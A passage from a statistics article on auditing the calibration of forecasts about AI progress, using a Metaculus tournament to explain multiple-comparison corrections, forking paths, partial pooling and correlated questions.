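| 69 | 68% | 1.2 times |

Their main example is a study of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). But other research on the sex of babies suggested that any real difference would be well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a study of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

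The same reasoning applies to the 41 yes-or-no questions about AI on which the Metaculus community expected about 17 events and 11 happened, a shortfall of 16 percentage points. If the true error were 10 points, similar to the errors of the AI models on the much larger set of automated questions, a two-sided test would detect it only about 30% of the time. A shortfall would have to be at least 14 points to be significant, so the observed 16 points could easily come from a real but smaller bias. The 10-point figure is only a rough guide, because the larger set covered other subjects and its forecasters were AI models.

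Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, recommends these calculations to others but says he would not typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since the original paper urges researchers to do the calculations both before and after collecting data. The two positions are compatible for an auditor of forecasts. The exaggeration comes from picking out the significant results, so an auditor who reports every estimate with its interval avoids it. With ten questions and a shift of 0.3, the estimates are right on average, but a typical one misses the true average PIT value by about 0.09, as much as the bias itself.

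## When should a bias found in one category be believed?

A category of ten questions can reliably reveal only a very large bias. Auditors still split small sets into categories because opposite biases can cancel out when the questions are pooled, as Prieto's category results suggest they did in the Metaculus tournament. But every extra test, and every decision about which questions belong together, adds another opportunity for a false finding.

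### Biases that cancel out

Weather forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting points and use the results, called an ensemble, as their forecast. To check it, they count how many members fall below the actual temperature, which gives a rough PIT value. Hamill (2001) showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that a histogram of these counts can be flat even when the ensembles are unreliable.

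Gneiting and colleagues simulated an example of this with 10,000 forecasts. Each had an equal chance of being half a standard deviation too high, half a standard deviation too low, or centred correctly with a standard deviation 30% too large. Every forecast was wrong, but the PIT values were almost uniform. The percentages in the table follow from their settings.

| Forecasts | PIT values in lowest tenth | In middle fifth | In highest tenth |
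|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Too low | 4% | 18% | 22% |
| Too wide | 5% | 26% | 5% |
| All together | 10% | 20% | 10% |

The share of PIT values at or below any point differs from the uniform share by at most 0.0032. With 69 questions, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs a gap about fifty times as large to reject uniformity. But an auditor who separated the three kinds of forecast would easily see the faults. Meteorologists have recommended checking subsets since at least 2001, but Dirkson and Buehner (2025) report in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that weather centres still rely heavily on pooled measures.

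The categories have to be based on information that was available before the outcomes were known. A category such as "tests on which AI made a breakthrough" would make almost anyone's forecasts look too low, because it includes only tests where AI did unusually well.

Hamill also warned that a U-shaped histogram, the usual sign of forecasts that are too narrow, can come from biases that differ between situations. This may have happened in the tournament, where the 69 pooled PIT values form a lopsided U with a standard deviation of 0.32, above the 0.29 expected from calibrated forecasts. The standard deviation is 0.31 for benchmarks, 0.23 for both hardware and the economy, and 0.19 for papers, so opposite biases in different categories could account for much of the U. The ranges may still have been too narrow, though, because a strong bias in one direction also lowers the standard deviation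 by squeezing PIT values together at one end.

### The cost of extra tests

If a forecaster is calibrated, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. With k independent tests, the probability of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

That is 18.5% for four tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

The best-known warning against trusting a result found in one category comes from ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Half of them received aspirin for a month and half received a placebo. Aspirin reduced the odds of dying from a vascular cause within five weeks by 23%. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) also gives the results by star sign. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% among patients born under Gemini or Libra, while it lowered them by 28% among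 everyone else.

The EBCTCG, a group that pools the results of breast cancer trials, lists this next to a similar result from an earlier heart attack trial, ISIS-1. In the first day or so, the drug atenolol reduced deaths by 71% among Leos (p < 0.01) and had no significant effect for any other star sign. Over the first week, only Scorpios had a significant benefit.

The ISIS-2 group concluded that the overall result is a better estimate of the benefit for patients of one star sign than the result for that sign alone. The group thought that biological differences, such as age, might change the size of the benefit but probably not its direction. That reasoning is weaker for forecasts. A crowd could easily underestimate AI benchmark results and overestimate the stock market, so an auditor can't assume that all categories are biased in the same direction.

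Several methods correct for the number of tests. Suppose the forecaster of the city's passenger numbers has resolved questions in four categories, with the invented p-values below. The other columns give the highest p-value that counts as significant under each method.

| Category | P-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trams | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
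| Buses | 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| Ferries | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| Cycle hire | 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of any false finding at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. Only the tram result is significant.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects more. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and checks that the smallest is at most 5%/4, the next at most 5%/3, then 5%/2, then 5%, stopping at the first failure. The thresholds can rise because if the tram finding is real, only three categories could still produce a false finding. Trams and buses pass, and ferries fail.

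The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of findings that are false. The threshold for the smallest p-value is 5% × 1/4, for the next 5% × 2/4, and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, then accepts that finding and every finding with a smaller p-value. Here the accepted findings are trams, buses and ferries. The method suits large numbers of tests, and *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (2026) applies it to tests run separately at each weather station. In an audit with four categories, one false finding could become the main result, so Holm's method is the better choice.

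The three approaches can also disagree on real data. *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2012) examines a programme for premature and underweight babies that ran at eight sites. Its effect was significant at seven sites without correction, six with Benjamini-Hochberg and five with Bonferroni.

### The tournament's four categories

These calculations apply the mean test to each of the tournament's categories, using the published PIT values and treating the questions as independent. The three right-hand columns give corrected p-values. Multiplying a p-value by the number of tests has the same effect as dividing the threshold by that number.

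| Category | Questions | Mean PIT value | z | P-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 17 | 0.23 | −3.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Computing hardware | 10 | 0.24 | −2.8 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 0.011 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Economy | 10 | 0.37 | −1.4 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

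The p-values for papers, hardware and benchmarks all stay below 0.05 under every correction, so running four tests is not enough to explain the findings.

The benchmark finding is the most fragile of these. The benchmark PIT values are a little more spread out than the mean test assumes. If the auditor uses each category's actual standard deviation, the Holm-corrected p-value for benchmarks rises from 0.023 to 0.054, while papers and hardware stay significant. None of these corrections accounts for questions that share a cause.

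### Whether the categories differ from each other

The table shows a significant bias for hardware but not for the economy. That isn't enough to conclude that forecasters were too optimistic about hardware but about right on the economy, because the difference between the two biases may not itself be significant. Gelman and Stern (2006) explain this in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

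The average PIT values for hardware and the economy differ by 0.13. Each average has a standard error of 0.091, so the difference has a standard error of √2 × 0.091, or 0.129. This gives a z of 1.0 and a p-value of 0.31. A blog post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives a similar example with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which are close to the two here. Two identical experiments could easily produce both, though most researchers would call the first strong evidence and the second no evidence.

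In an invented trial that the EBCTCG uses as an example, 18 of 500 patients born on even dates die with the treatment and 22 of 500 die without it. Among those born on odd dates, 22 die with it and 38 without. The treatment appears to work only in the odd-date group, whose p-value is below 0.05. Chance alone would produce a difference between the two groups' results at least this large about one time in eight.

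To find out whether categories differ, the auditor has to test the difference. For several categories at once, the statistic is

Q = 12 × Σ nᵢ(Ūᵢ − Ū)²,

where nᵢ is the number of questions in a category, Ūᵢ is its average PIT value and Ū is the average over all the questions. If every category has the same true average, Q follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories. For the tournament, Q is about 28 with 3 degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold is 7.8, and luck would produce a value of 28 only about three times in a million. An ordinary analysis of variance, which estimates the spread from the data, also gives a p-value below 0.0001.

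Nearly all of this variation comes from the gap between benchmarks and the other categories. Among papers, hardware and the economy alone, Q is 1.7 with 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.42). The 37 questions in those categories have an average PIT value of 0.27, and there is no good reason in the record to treat the economy as an exception. An exception is still possible, because a test comparing two groups of ten questions would detect a difference 80% of the time only if their true averages were about 0.36 apart.

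A test of differences doesn't protect against a split chosen after seeing the results. In ISIS-2, a test comparing Gemini and Libra with the other ten star signs would have given a p-value below 0.01. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, and nobody would have picked those two beforehand.

### Choices that nobody counts

Corrections account only for the tests the auditor knows about. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that multiple comparisons can be a problem even for a researcher who runs a single test. They think "fishing", in which someone runs many tests and reports the best one, is less common than a practice in which the researcher looks at the data, makes a series of sensible decisions and runs one test, but would have made different decisions if the data had been different.

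One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study of whether men's upper-body strength affects their views on redistributing wealth. Among American participants, the reported pattern became significant only after the researchers removed two questions that they considered unreliable in the United States. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but these decisions depended on the data, so the p-value can't be interpreted in the usual way.

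An auditor of the Metaculus record faces similar decisions about which questions to exclude.

| Category | Questions excluded | Questions left | Mean PIT value | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | None | 32 | 0.63 | 0.011 |
| Benchmarks | Three with a PIT value of 0 | 29 | 0.69 | 0.0003 |
| Hardware | None | 10 | 0.24 | 0.005 |
| Hardware | Two on the US share of supercomputing | 8 | 0.15 | 0.0006 |
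| Hardware | Two on graphics-chip prices | 8 | 0.30 | 0.053 |

There is an argument for each exclusion. The three benchmark results were at the bottom of the forecasters' scales, so their PIT values of 0 are partly an artefact, but dropping them removes evidence of slow progress. Keeping them with a value of 0.125 gives an average of 0.64. The US share of supercomputing is a doubtful measure of AI progress. The graphics-chip questions reflect one price spike, but a good forecast should have allowed for price spikes. An auditor could get whichever hardware result they wanted, either a strong finding by dropping the supercomputing questions or no finding by dropping the graphics-chip questions.

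The auditor also chose how to divide the questions. Of the 32 benchmark questions, the 19 about image recognition have an average PIT value of 0.73 (p = 0.0005), and the 11 about language have an average of 0.57 (p = 0.43). The difference between the two averages has a p-value of 0.14, which is weak support for reporting that AI beat expectations at vision but not at language.

Dividing by due date suggests a different explanation of the benchmark results.

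| Due date | Benchmark questions | Mean PIT value | All questions | Mean PIT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2021 | 11 | 0.77 | 24 | 0.55 |
| July 2021 to January 2022 | 10 | 0.65 | 22 | 0.42 |
| Later, up to February 2023 | 11 | 0.47 | 23 | 0.33 |

All the benchmark questions in these rows came due in June 2021, January 2022 or February 2023. On this split, forecasters underestimated benchmark progress over the first few months but were about right over two years. Forecasts of the best score on COCO, a test of how well AI finds objects in images, fit this explanation. For June 2021, the middle half of the forecast ran from 57.3 to 57.6, almost no change from the record at the time, and the result was 58.7. For February 2023, the middle half ran from 60.9 to 66.2, and the result was 65.4.

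Over all 69 questions, the latest group averages 0.33, with a p-value of 0.004. An auditor who began with due dates could report that forecasters overestimated AI progress in 2022 and early 2023, and the finding would remain significant after correcting for the three periods tested.

This split was also chosen after seeing the data, so its p-values are no more trustworthy than those for the categories. The differences among the averages of the three benchmark groups fall just short of significance (p = 0.054). Comparing June 2021 directly with February 2023 gives p = 0.017, but there would be no reason to leave out the middle group without having seen the trend.

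This section has run nine tests on categories, benchmark due dates and types of benchmark. After Holm's correction, papers and hardware remain significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.001 and 0.03, but the p-value for all benchmarks rises to 0.057. Nine is an undercount, because it leaves out the exclusions and any other splits the auditor might have tried if these had shown nothing interesting. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, considers stricter thresholds, registering the analysis in advance, checking how results change under other choices, and abandoning the usual framework of hypothesis tests. It is too late to register an analysis of forecasts that have already resolved, so the tables above are an attempt to check how the results change under other choices.

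### Partial pooling

A different approach is to estimate the bias in every category at once and to distrust estimates that rest on little data. Complete pooling would give every category the overall average. No pooling would take each category's own average at face value. Partial pooling is a compromise between them:

estimate = (Ūᵢ/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²).

Here s² is the variance of a category's average due to luck, which is 1/(12nᵢ) for independent questions. The overall average is μ, and τ is the standard deviation of the true category averages around it. If a category has few questions, s² is large and its estimate moves toward μ. If the true category averages differ a lot, τ² is large and each estimate stays close to its category's own average.

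The auditor can estimate τ from Q, because Q would average 3 if the four categories didn't differ and anything above that is a sign of real differences:

τ² = (Q − 3) / (12 × (n − Σnᵢ²/n)) = 25.2/565 = 0.045.

So τ is about 0.21, and the corresponding overall average is 0.37. This is lower than the 0.44 for all 69 questions because, when categories differ this much, the method weights categories almost equally instead of weighting questions equally.

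For hardware, 1/s² is 120 and 1/τ² is about 22.4. The estimate is

(0.242 × 120 + 0.373 × 22.4) / (120 + 22.4) = 0.26.

The hardware average moves only from 0.24 to 0.26, so the apparent bias remains. The new average has a standard deviation of 1/√142.4, or 0.084, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.43. The average for benchmarks moves from 0.63 to 0.61 and the average for papers from 0.23 to 0.24, while the average for the economy stays at 0.37.

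The pull is weak because the categories are far apart, but four categories are too few to estimate τ well. If τ were 0.1, the hardware estimate would be 0.31. The interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats μ and τ as known.

Pooling changes estimates much more when the differences between them are mostly luck. Gelman and colleagues describe experiments in eight schools on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The raw estimates of the benefit ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. Partial pooling narrowed the range to between 5 and 11 points, and the estimate of 28 fell to 11.

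They then simulated such experiments 1,000 times, assuming the true effects varied between schools with a standard deviation of 5 points. In each simulation they compared every pair of schools. Without pooling or correction, at least one comparison was significant in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant comparisons had the right sign. With partial pooling, at least one comparison was significant in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of the significant comparisons had the right sign.

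### Whether pooling replaces corrections

Gelman and colleagues conclude that multilevel models like this one usually make corrections unnecessary. Corrections leave the estimates where they are and widen the intervals, whereas pooling moves the estimates toward each other. For two categories of equal size, it multiplies the z for their difference by

1/√(1 + s²/τ²),

which is always less than 1 and is close to 0 when the categories barely differ. The method is therefore cautious when caution is needed. When real differences are large, it can be bolder than a correction. On average maths scores in the US states, it supported more confident comparisons than the Benjamini-Hochberg method did.

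They also object to the purpose of corrections. A correction guards against finding an effect when the true effect is exactly zero, but they think effects in social science are rarely exactly zero. They worry more about getting an effect's sign wrong or greatly misjudging its size. Their argument applies well to forecasts, since no crowd is perfectly calibrated in any category and an auditor mostly wants to know which way the forecasts err and by how much.

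The argument depends on the model. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) reaches the conclusion in its title by assuming that the prior distribution and the model of the data are both correct. In the tournament, this means assuming that the categories' true averages come from a common bell curve, and four categories are too few to test that. An auditor could instead assume that benchmarks are a different kind of question from the rest, which would pull the estimates for hardware, papers and the economy toward 0.27 and leave the benchmark estimate unchanged. Ogle et al. (2019) review methods for ecologists and note that multiple comparisons may be of little concern in these models because of partial pooling, but also that the field lacks a clear procedure for dealing with them.

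Gelman and colleagues allow an exception for the study that reported more daughters among attractive parents. They count 20 comparisons that its author could have made, and think a correction may be reasonable because the true differences are so small. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.0025, so the reported p-value of 0.015 is no longer significant.

Pooling doesn't remove the forking paths either, because a model can only pool the categories that someone put into it. Gelman (2014) called it "one of life's horrible ironies" that, after writing a paper on not worrying about multiple comparisons, he now spent a lot of time worrying about them. Gelman (2017) later recommended analysing all the comparisons in one model instead of picking a few and adjusting their p-values.

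For the tournament, that would mean including both category and due date in one model, to test the two explanations of the benchmark results against each other. The 69 questions would then fall into twelve groups, four of them with only three questions each.

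## What if many questions share the same cause?

The p-values for the tournament's categories are calculated as if its 69 questions were separate pieces of evidence, but many nearly repeat each other. Three asked for the best COCO score at successive dates, and two asked about the performance per dollar of graphics chips at dates seven months apart. When one forecast in such a group is too low, the others usually are too, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

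### Why calibrated forecasts miss together

Suppose a forecaster predicts in January what a share price will be in one year and in two years. The price moves unpredictably every month, and the forecaster states exactly the right amount of uncertainty. Each PIT value is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But the two-year price change includes the first year's change, so if the price crashes in March, both results will probably be lower than forecast.

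If each month's movement is independent and has variance v, the movement over h months has variance hv. Two horizons, h₁ and the longer h₂, have h₁ months in common, so the correlation between the two movements is

h₁v / √(h₁v × h₂v) = √(h₁/h₂).

The correlation is 0.71 for one year and two years, and 0.5 for six months and two years. The correlations between the PIT values are almost the same, 0.69 and 0.48.

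*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) allows for this in its definition of calibration. When forecasts look more than one step ahead, those made close together may have dependent PIT values because their horizons overlap. An auditor of monthly forecasts that look six months ahead can use every sixth forecast to avoid most of the overlap. That doesn't work for the tournament, because all its questions had closed by about April 2021 and the longer horizons contain the shorter ones.

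Questions with the same horizon but different subjects can also share a cause. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election in November 2024. Paleka and colleagues use this case to show how a forecaster could game a contest. An honest forecaster writing in September 2024 would average over the two possible winners. One who assumed a winner would have about an even chance of looking brilliant on dozens of questions at once, and otherwise would look terrible on them.

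A test of uniformity can't detect any of this. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that PIT values can be uniform even when they are dependent over time, so some economists reserve the term "complete calibration" for values that are both uniform and independent.

### The effective sample size

Let σ² be the variance of each PIT value and r the average correlation over all pairs of questions. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With n questions there are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances (each pair counts twice), so

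Var(ΣU) = nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ².

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(Ū) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The first factor is the variance for independent questions, and the bracket is the variance inflation. Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

The mean test's z uses only the first factor. If the forecasts are calibrated but correlated, z has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the bracket instead of 1, and it exceeds 1.96 too often. These are the figures for 69 questions.

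| Average correlation r | Variance inflation | Effective sample size | False findings by a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 69 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 2.4 | 29 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 4.4 | 16 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 9 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 21.4 | 3 | 67% |

A correlation of 0.1 between results is enough to make the test wrong about half the time. It is also hard to notice, since one result would explain only 1% of the variation in another.

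Adding questions helps less and less, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this effect for AI models that graded the same answers repeatedly. For the model whose gradings were least correlated, ten gradings were equivalent to 1.81 independent ones. Twenty would be equivalent to 1.89, and an unlimited number to 1.99.

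In the tournament, only 53 of the 2,346 possible pairs of questions belong to the same series, meaning that they ask about the same quantity at different dates. The correlation inside a series is about 0.5, even after allowing each category its own average, which is roughly what overlapping horizons would produce. If there were no other correlation, r would be only 0.011, but the 69 questions would carry about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the 5% test would give a false positive about 14% of the time.

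Now suppose that different series in the same category also have a correlation of 0.1. There are 669 such pairs, and they raise r to 0.04. The questions are then equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the error rate is 31%. The many weak correlations raise the error rate more than the few strong ones do, and they are much harder to see in the data.

Metaculus proposed a rough correction in 2024 for a contest between AI systems and professional forecasters. One of its examples is a set of questions asking which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. The disease would probably either spread to many of them or stay contained, so the set is worth more than one question but far fewer than 15. For a group of N logically related questions, Metaculus gives each the weight

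log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Three related questions count as 1.5 in total. Metaculus then runs a t-test with the sum of the weights as the sample size. If an auditor applied this formula to the tournament's series, the 69 questions would count as about 38, close to the 39 above.

The formula implies a correlation of 0.89 for a pair, 0.5 for a group of three and 0.16 for a group of 64. Metaculus says that the weights are partly subjective and that reasonable people could disagree about them.

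Weights that suit a contest of forecasting skill can also be wrong for testing directional bias. Metaculus gives the example of 64 questions, one for each team in a basketball championship, asking whether that team will win. Together they would count as about six questions. But exactly one team wins, so if the 64 forecasts add up to 100%, the actual number of wins always equals the expected number. The group therefore can't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall.

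### The tournament by series

A simple way to deal with correlation within a series is to average the series' PIT values and treat each average as one observation. The calculations here apply this method to the tournament, again using Prieto's published values. The 69 questions form 30 series: 14 have three questions, 11 have two and five have one.

For each category, the auditor averages the series averages, subtracts 0.5 and divides by the standard error of that average, estimated from how much the series averages differ. The result follows a t distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution because the spread is estimated from few values. The series vary in length, so some averages are more reliable than others, but the t-test on group averages remains valid for groups of unequal variability at significance levels up to about 8.3%, according to *New Approaches to Robust Inference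 on Market (Non-)Efficiency* (2020). This assumes the averages are independent and roughly normal, which is doubtful for the shortest series.

| Category | Questions | Series | Average | t | P-value | Holm | Question-level p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 17 | 6 | 0.24 | −3.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |
| Economy | 10 | 6 | 0.34 | −2.3 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Computing hardware | 10 | 5 | 0.25 | −2.4 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
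| Benchmarks | 32 | 13 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.011 |

The averages have barely moved, but the evidence is much weaker. Three categories had significant biases when each question counted separately, but none does now after Holm's correction. The economy's p-value fell because five of its six series averages are close together, between 0.31 and 0.48, which makes the standard error small. With only six values, that closeness could easily be luck.

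The benchmark result still depends on the three PIT values of 0 from the bottom of the forecasters' scales. Replacing them with 0.125 lowers the p-value from 0.15 to 0.08.

The categories still differ. An analysis of variance on the 30 series averages gives F = 5.2 with 3 and 26 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.006. As with the individual questions, the gap is mainly between benchmarks and the other categories.

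The 17 series outside the benchmarks are the strongest evidence in the record. Their averages have a mean of 0.28, and 16 of the 17 are below 0.5. A t-test on all 17 together gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The decision to combine them came after the three categories looked alike, but correcting for a handful of alternative groupings would not remove a result this strong. The result depends much more on whether the 17 series, which cover papers, computers and share prices, are independent.

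Even the number of series is a matter of judgement. One hardware series is the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer, and another is the total speed of the top 500, which includes the fastest. If the auditor merges them, hardware has four series and its p-value rises from 0.07 to 0.16.

### Methods for a small number of clusters

Economists call groups like these series "clusters" and have several ways to test clustered data. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) explains when these methods work. They all allow any correlation within a cluster but assume none between clusters.

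The most common method keeps every question and changes only the standard error. For an average PIT value, the auditor sums each cluster's deviations from the overall average, squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. If deviations in a cluster point the same way, their total is large and so is the standard error. With a small adjustment for the number of clusters, the standard error for all 69 questions is 0.054, compared with 0.035 when the questions are treated as independent. The pooled z of −1.8 becomes a t of −1.2, and the p-value rises from 0.07 to 0.25.

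The choice of clusters can matter a great deal, even in a large dataset. MacKinnon and colleagues used records of 1.5 million American teenagers to estimate how minimum wages affect employment. The estimate is slightly negative and stays the same however the records are clustered, but its p-value changes.

| Clusters | Number | P-value for the effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Below 0.000001 |
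| State in a given year | 765 | 0.008 |
| State | 51 | 0.18 |
| Region | 9 | 0.34 |

Clusters that are too small produce far too many false findings, and the problem gets worse as the sample grows within the same clusters. Clusters that are too large can also produce some false findings, and they reduce power, especially when there are few of them. A cautious rule is to use whichever clustering level gives the largest standard error.

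Cluster-robust standard errors are often too small when there are few clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues say no number of clusters is always enough. Twenty can be enough in favourable cases, while 200 can be too few if one cluster is much larger than the rest. They recommend always reporting the number of clusters, which they consider even more important than the number of observations.

They also recommend running a wild cluster bootstrap almost every time. For PIT values, it has a simple version:

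1. Subtract 0.5 from every PIT value.
2. Toss a coin for each series, and if it lands tails, reverse the signs of all that series' deviations together.
3. Recalculate the t statistic.
4. Repeat for many sets of coin tosses, and count how often the result is at least as far from 0 as the real one.

If the forecasts are calibrated, a series that came out high could just as easily have come out low. The test therefore reverses whole series, which preserves the correlation within each one. Applying it to the series averages gives p-values of about 0.15 for benchmarks, 0.13 for hardware, and 0.03 each for papers and the economy.

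With G series there are only 2ᴳ patterns of coin tosses. Hardware has five series and so 32 patterns. The most extreme result and its mirror image make up two of these, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, and no hardware result could be significant at the 5% level. Papers and the economy have six series each, and all twelve averages are below 0.5. Both groups therefore have the most extreme result possible, but the p-value for each is 2/64, or 0.03, and Holm's method would require 0.0125 for the smallest of four p-values. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a version that multiplies each cluster by one of six numbers instead of 1 or −1. That gives many more patterns, but it adds no information about the forecasts.

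A permutation test is a good way to check whether two categories differ. The auditor shuffles the category labels among the series, keeping each series whole, and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. With five hardware series and six paper series, there are 462 possible labelings.

The usual permutation test assumes that all the series are equally variable. Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters*, showed how to drop that assumption by making the threshold stricter. With five clusters (here, series) in one group and six in the other, a one-sided 5% test needs a permutation p-value of 0.0108 or less. The method works at conventional significance levels only with at least four clusters in each group. It also assumes that each cluster is large enough for its average to be roughly normal, and series of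 one to three questions are too small for that.

Bayesian models are another option. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared ways of calculating confidence intervals for AI test scores when several questions concern the same passage of text. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage across different sample sizes. Such a model must assume how strong the correlation within a cluster is likely to be, and with five or six clusters that assumption will strongly affect the result.

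### Shocks to a whole category or period

These methods all fail if a single event moves several clusters at once. The tournament has at least three candidates.

The first is the rise in graphics-chip prices that caused the two largest hardware misses. Both misses belong to one series, so averaging already reduces them to a single observation. Without that series, the p-value for hardware is 0.18.

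Share prices fell in 2022. The median forecast for Alphabet's market value in February 2023 was $1.84 trillion, and the result was $1.05 trillion. For a fund of technology shares, the median forecast was 461 and the result was 281. The PIT values for these two questions are 0.01 and 0.04. The questions are in different series, so the t-test counts them as independent misses. The other eight economic questions have an average PIT value of 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected from calibrated forecasts. Nearly all the evidence that forecasters overestimated the economy therefore comes from the 2022 fall in share prices.

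The number of new AI papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, also grew more slowly than forecasters expected. They predicted about 9,600 papers on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, and about 8,100 appeared. The forecasts for computer vision and reinforcement learning were too high as well. For these three fields, all six PIT values for periods ending in 2022 or 2023 are 0.06 or lower. But the two-year counts include 11 months of the one-year counts, and the three fields share many researchers and conferences, so the six low values could be close to a single miss.

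It is hard to say whether that miss reflected a bias. Prieto's notes suggest that forecasters expected exponential growth to continue. If such growth usually slows down and forecasters always extrapolate it, they will make the same mistake again. If it usually continues and 2021 was an exception, the forecasts may have been reasonable.

The t-test on series averages is especially misleading when the series share a shock. The shock moves all the averages in the same direction without increasing the differences between them, and the standard error depends on those differences. If calibrated forecasts produce series averages with a correlation of 0.3, the 5% test falsely detects bias about 23% of the time with six series and about 41% of the time with 13. The rate rises because extra series reduce the standard error but not the effect of the shock.

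The average deviation from 0.5 in one period has three parts:

average deviation = bias + shock + noise.

Adding questions reduces the noise, but the bias and the shock affect all the questions alike, so the auditor can only learn their sum. That is why bias and an unlucky year gave identical counts in the passenger example, and why no test on a single period can separate them.

*Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (2015) describes the same problem in economics. In one example, a researcher uses data on many people at one time to estimate their risk aversion, but a common shock affects them all. Any assumption about the shock's average size fits the data equally well when paired with a matching level of risk aversion. The solution is to combine these data with data over time.

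When many questions share the same cause, the forecasts need to cover several periods. If the correlation within a period is 0.3, even unlimited questions from one period give no more information than 3.3 independent ones. Five separate periods could give as much information as up to 17 independent questions, enough to reliably detect a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations.

The periods have to differ both in when the forecasts were made and in when the questions resolve. Paleka and colleagues recommend this so that the outcome of an event such as the 2024 election is unknown in only one period. They add that an event as large as the COVID-19 pandemic would still affect almost every question about the real world.

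The tournament's three main due dates, in June 2021, January 2022 and February 2023, don't meet this standard. Forecasters made all their predictions in about the same few months, so a surprise in the spring of 2021 could affect the results at all three dates. For a test of directional bias, the tournament is closer to one period than to three.

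## Have forecasts of AI progress kept missing in the same direction?

The tournament is close to a single period, so the real test of its category biases is whether they recur on questions that forecasters answered at another time. In August 2023, Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, asked in the comments under Prieto's post how much of the biases might be a statistical artefact, and how likely Metaculus was to underestimate benchmark progress again on a similar number of new questions.

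Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. Without a prior opinion either way, the tournament's benchmark series alone would support a little over 90%. He didn't assume the error would continue, because forecasters might have learned from it or AI progress might slow down. He wouldn't have bet on a slowdown, but he thought forecasters had already begun to learn. He trusted the results for the other categories less, since they had fewer questions and the biggest hardware misses came from temporary causes.

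A week later Mühlbacher announced a Metaculus question on how much the community would continue to underestimate benchmark progress. He advised people to centre their forecasts on 0.5 if they expected good calibration and above 0.5 if they expected the bias to persist. If the community is calibrated and 32 new questions are independent, their average PIT value will fall between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time. The tournament had 13 benchmark series, and if the new questions carry only as much information as 13 independent ones, the range widens to between 0.34 and 0.66. The tournament's average of 0.63 is inside that wider range, so even an exact repeat would have done little to show whether the bias had persisted.

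Asking the question could also change its answer. Mühlbacher suggested that if the question's forecast moved far from 0.5, people should adjust their forecasts on the benchmark questions. He added that forecasters might overreact to Prieto's post. An average near 0.5 could therefore mean that the first finding was luck, or that it was real and forecasters corrected for it. The discussion ends with the question's launch, but other groups have since scored their own forecasts.

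### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

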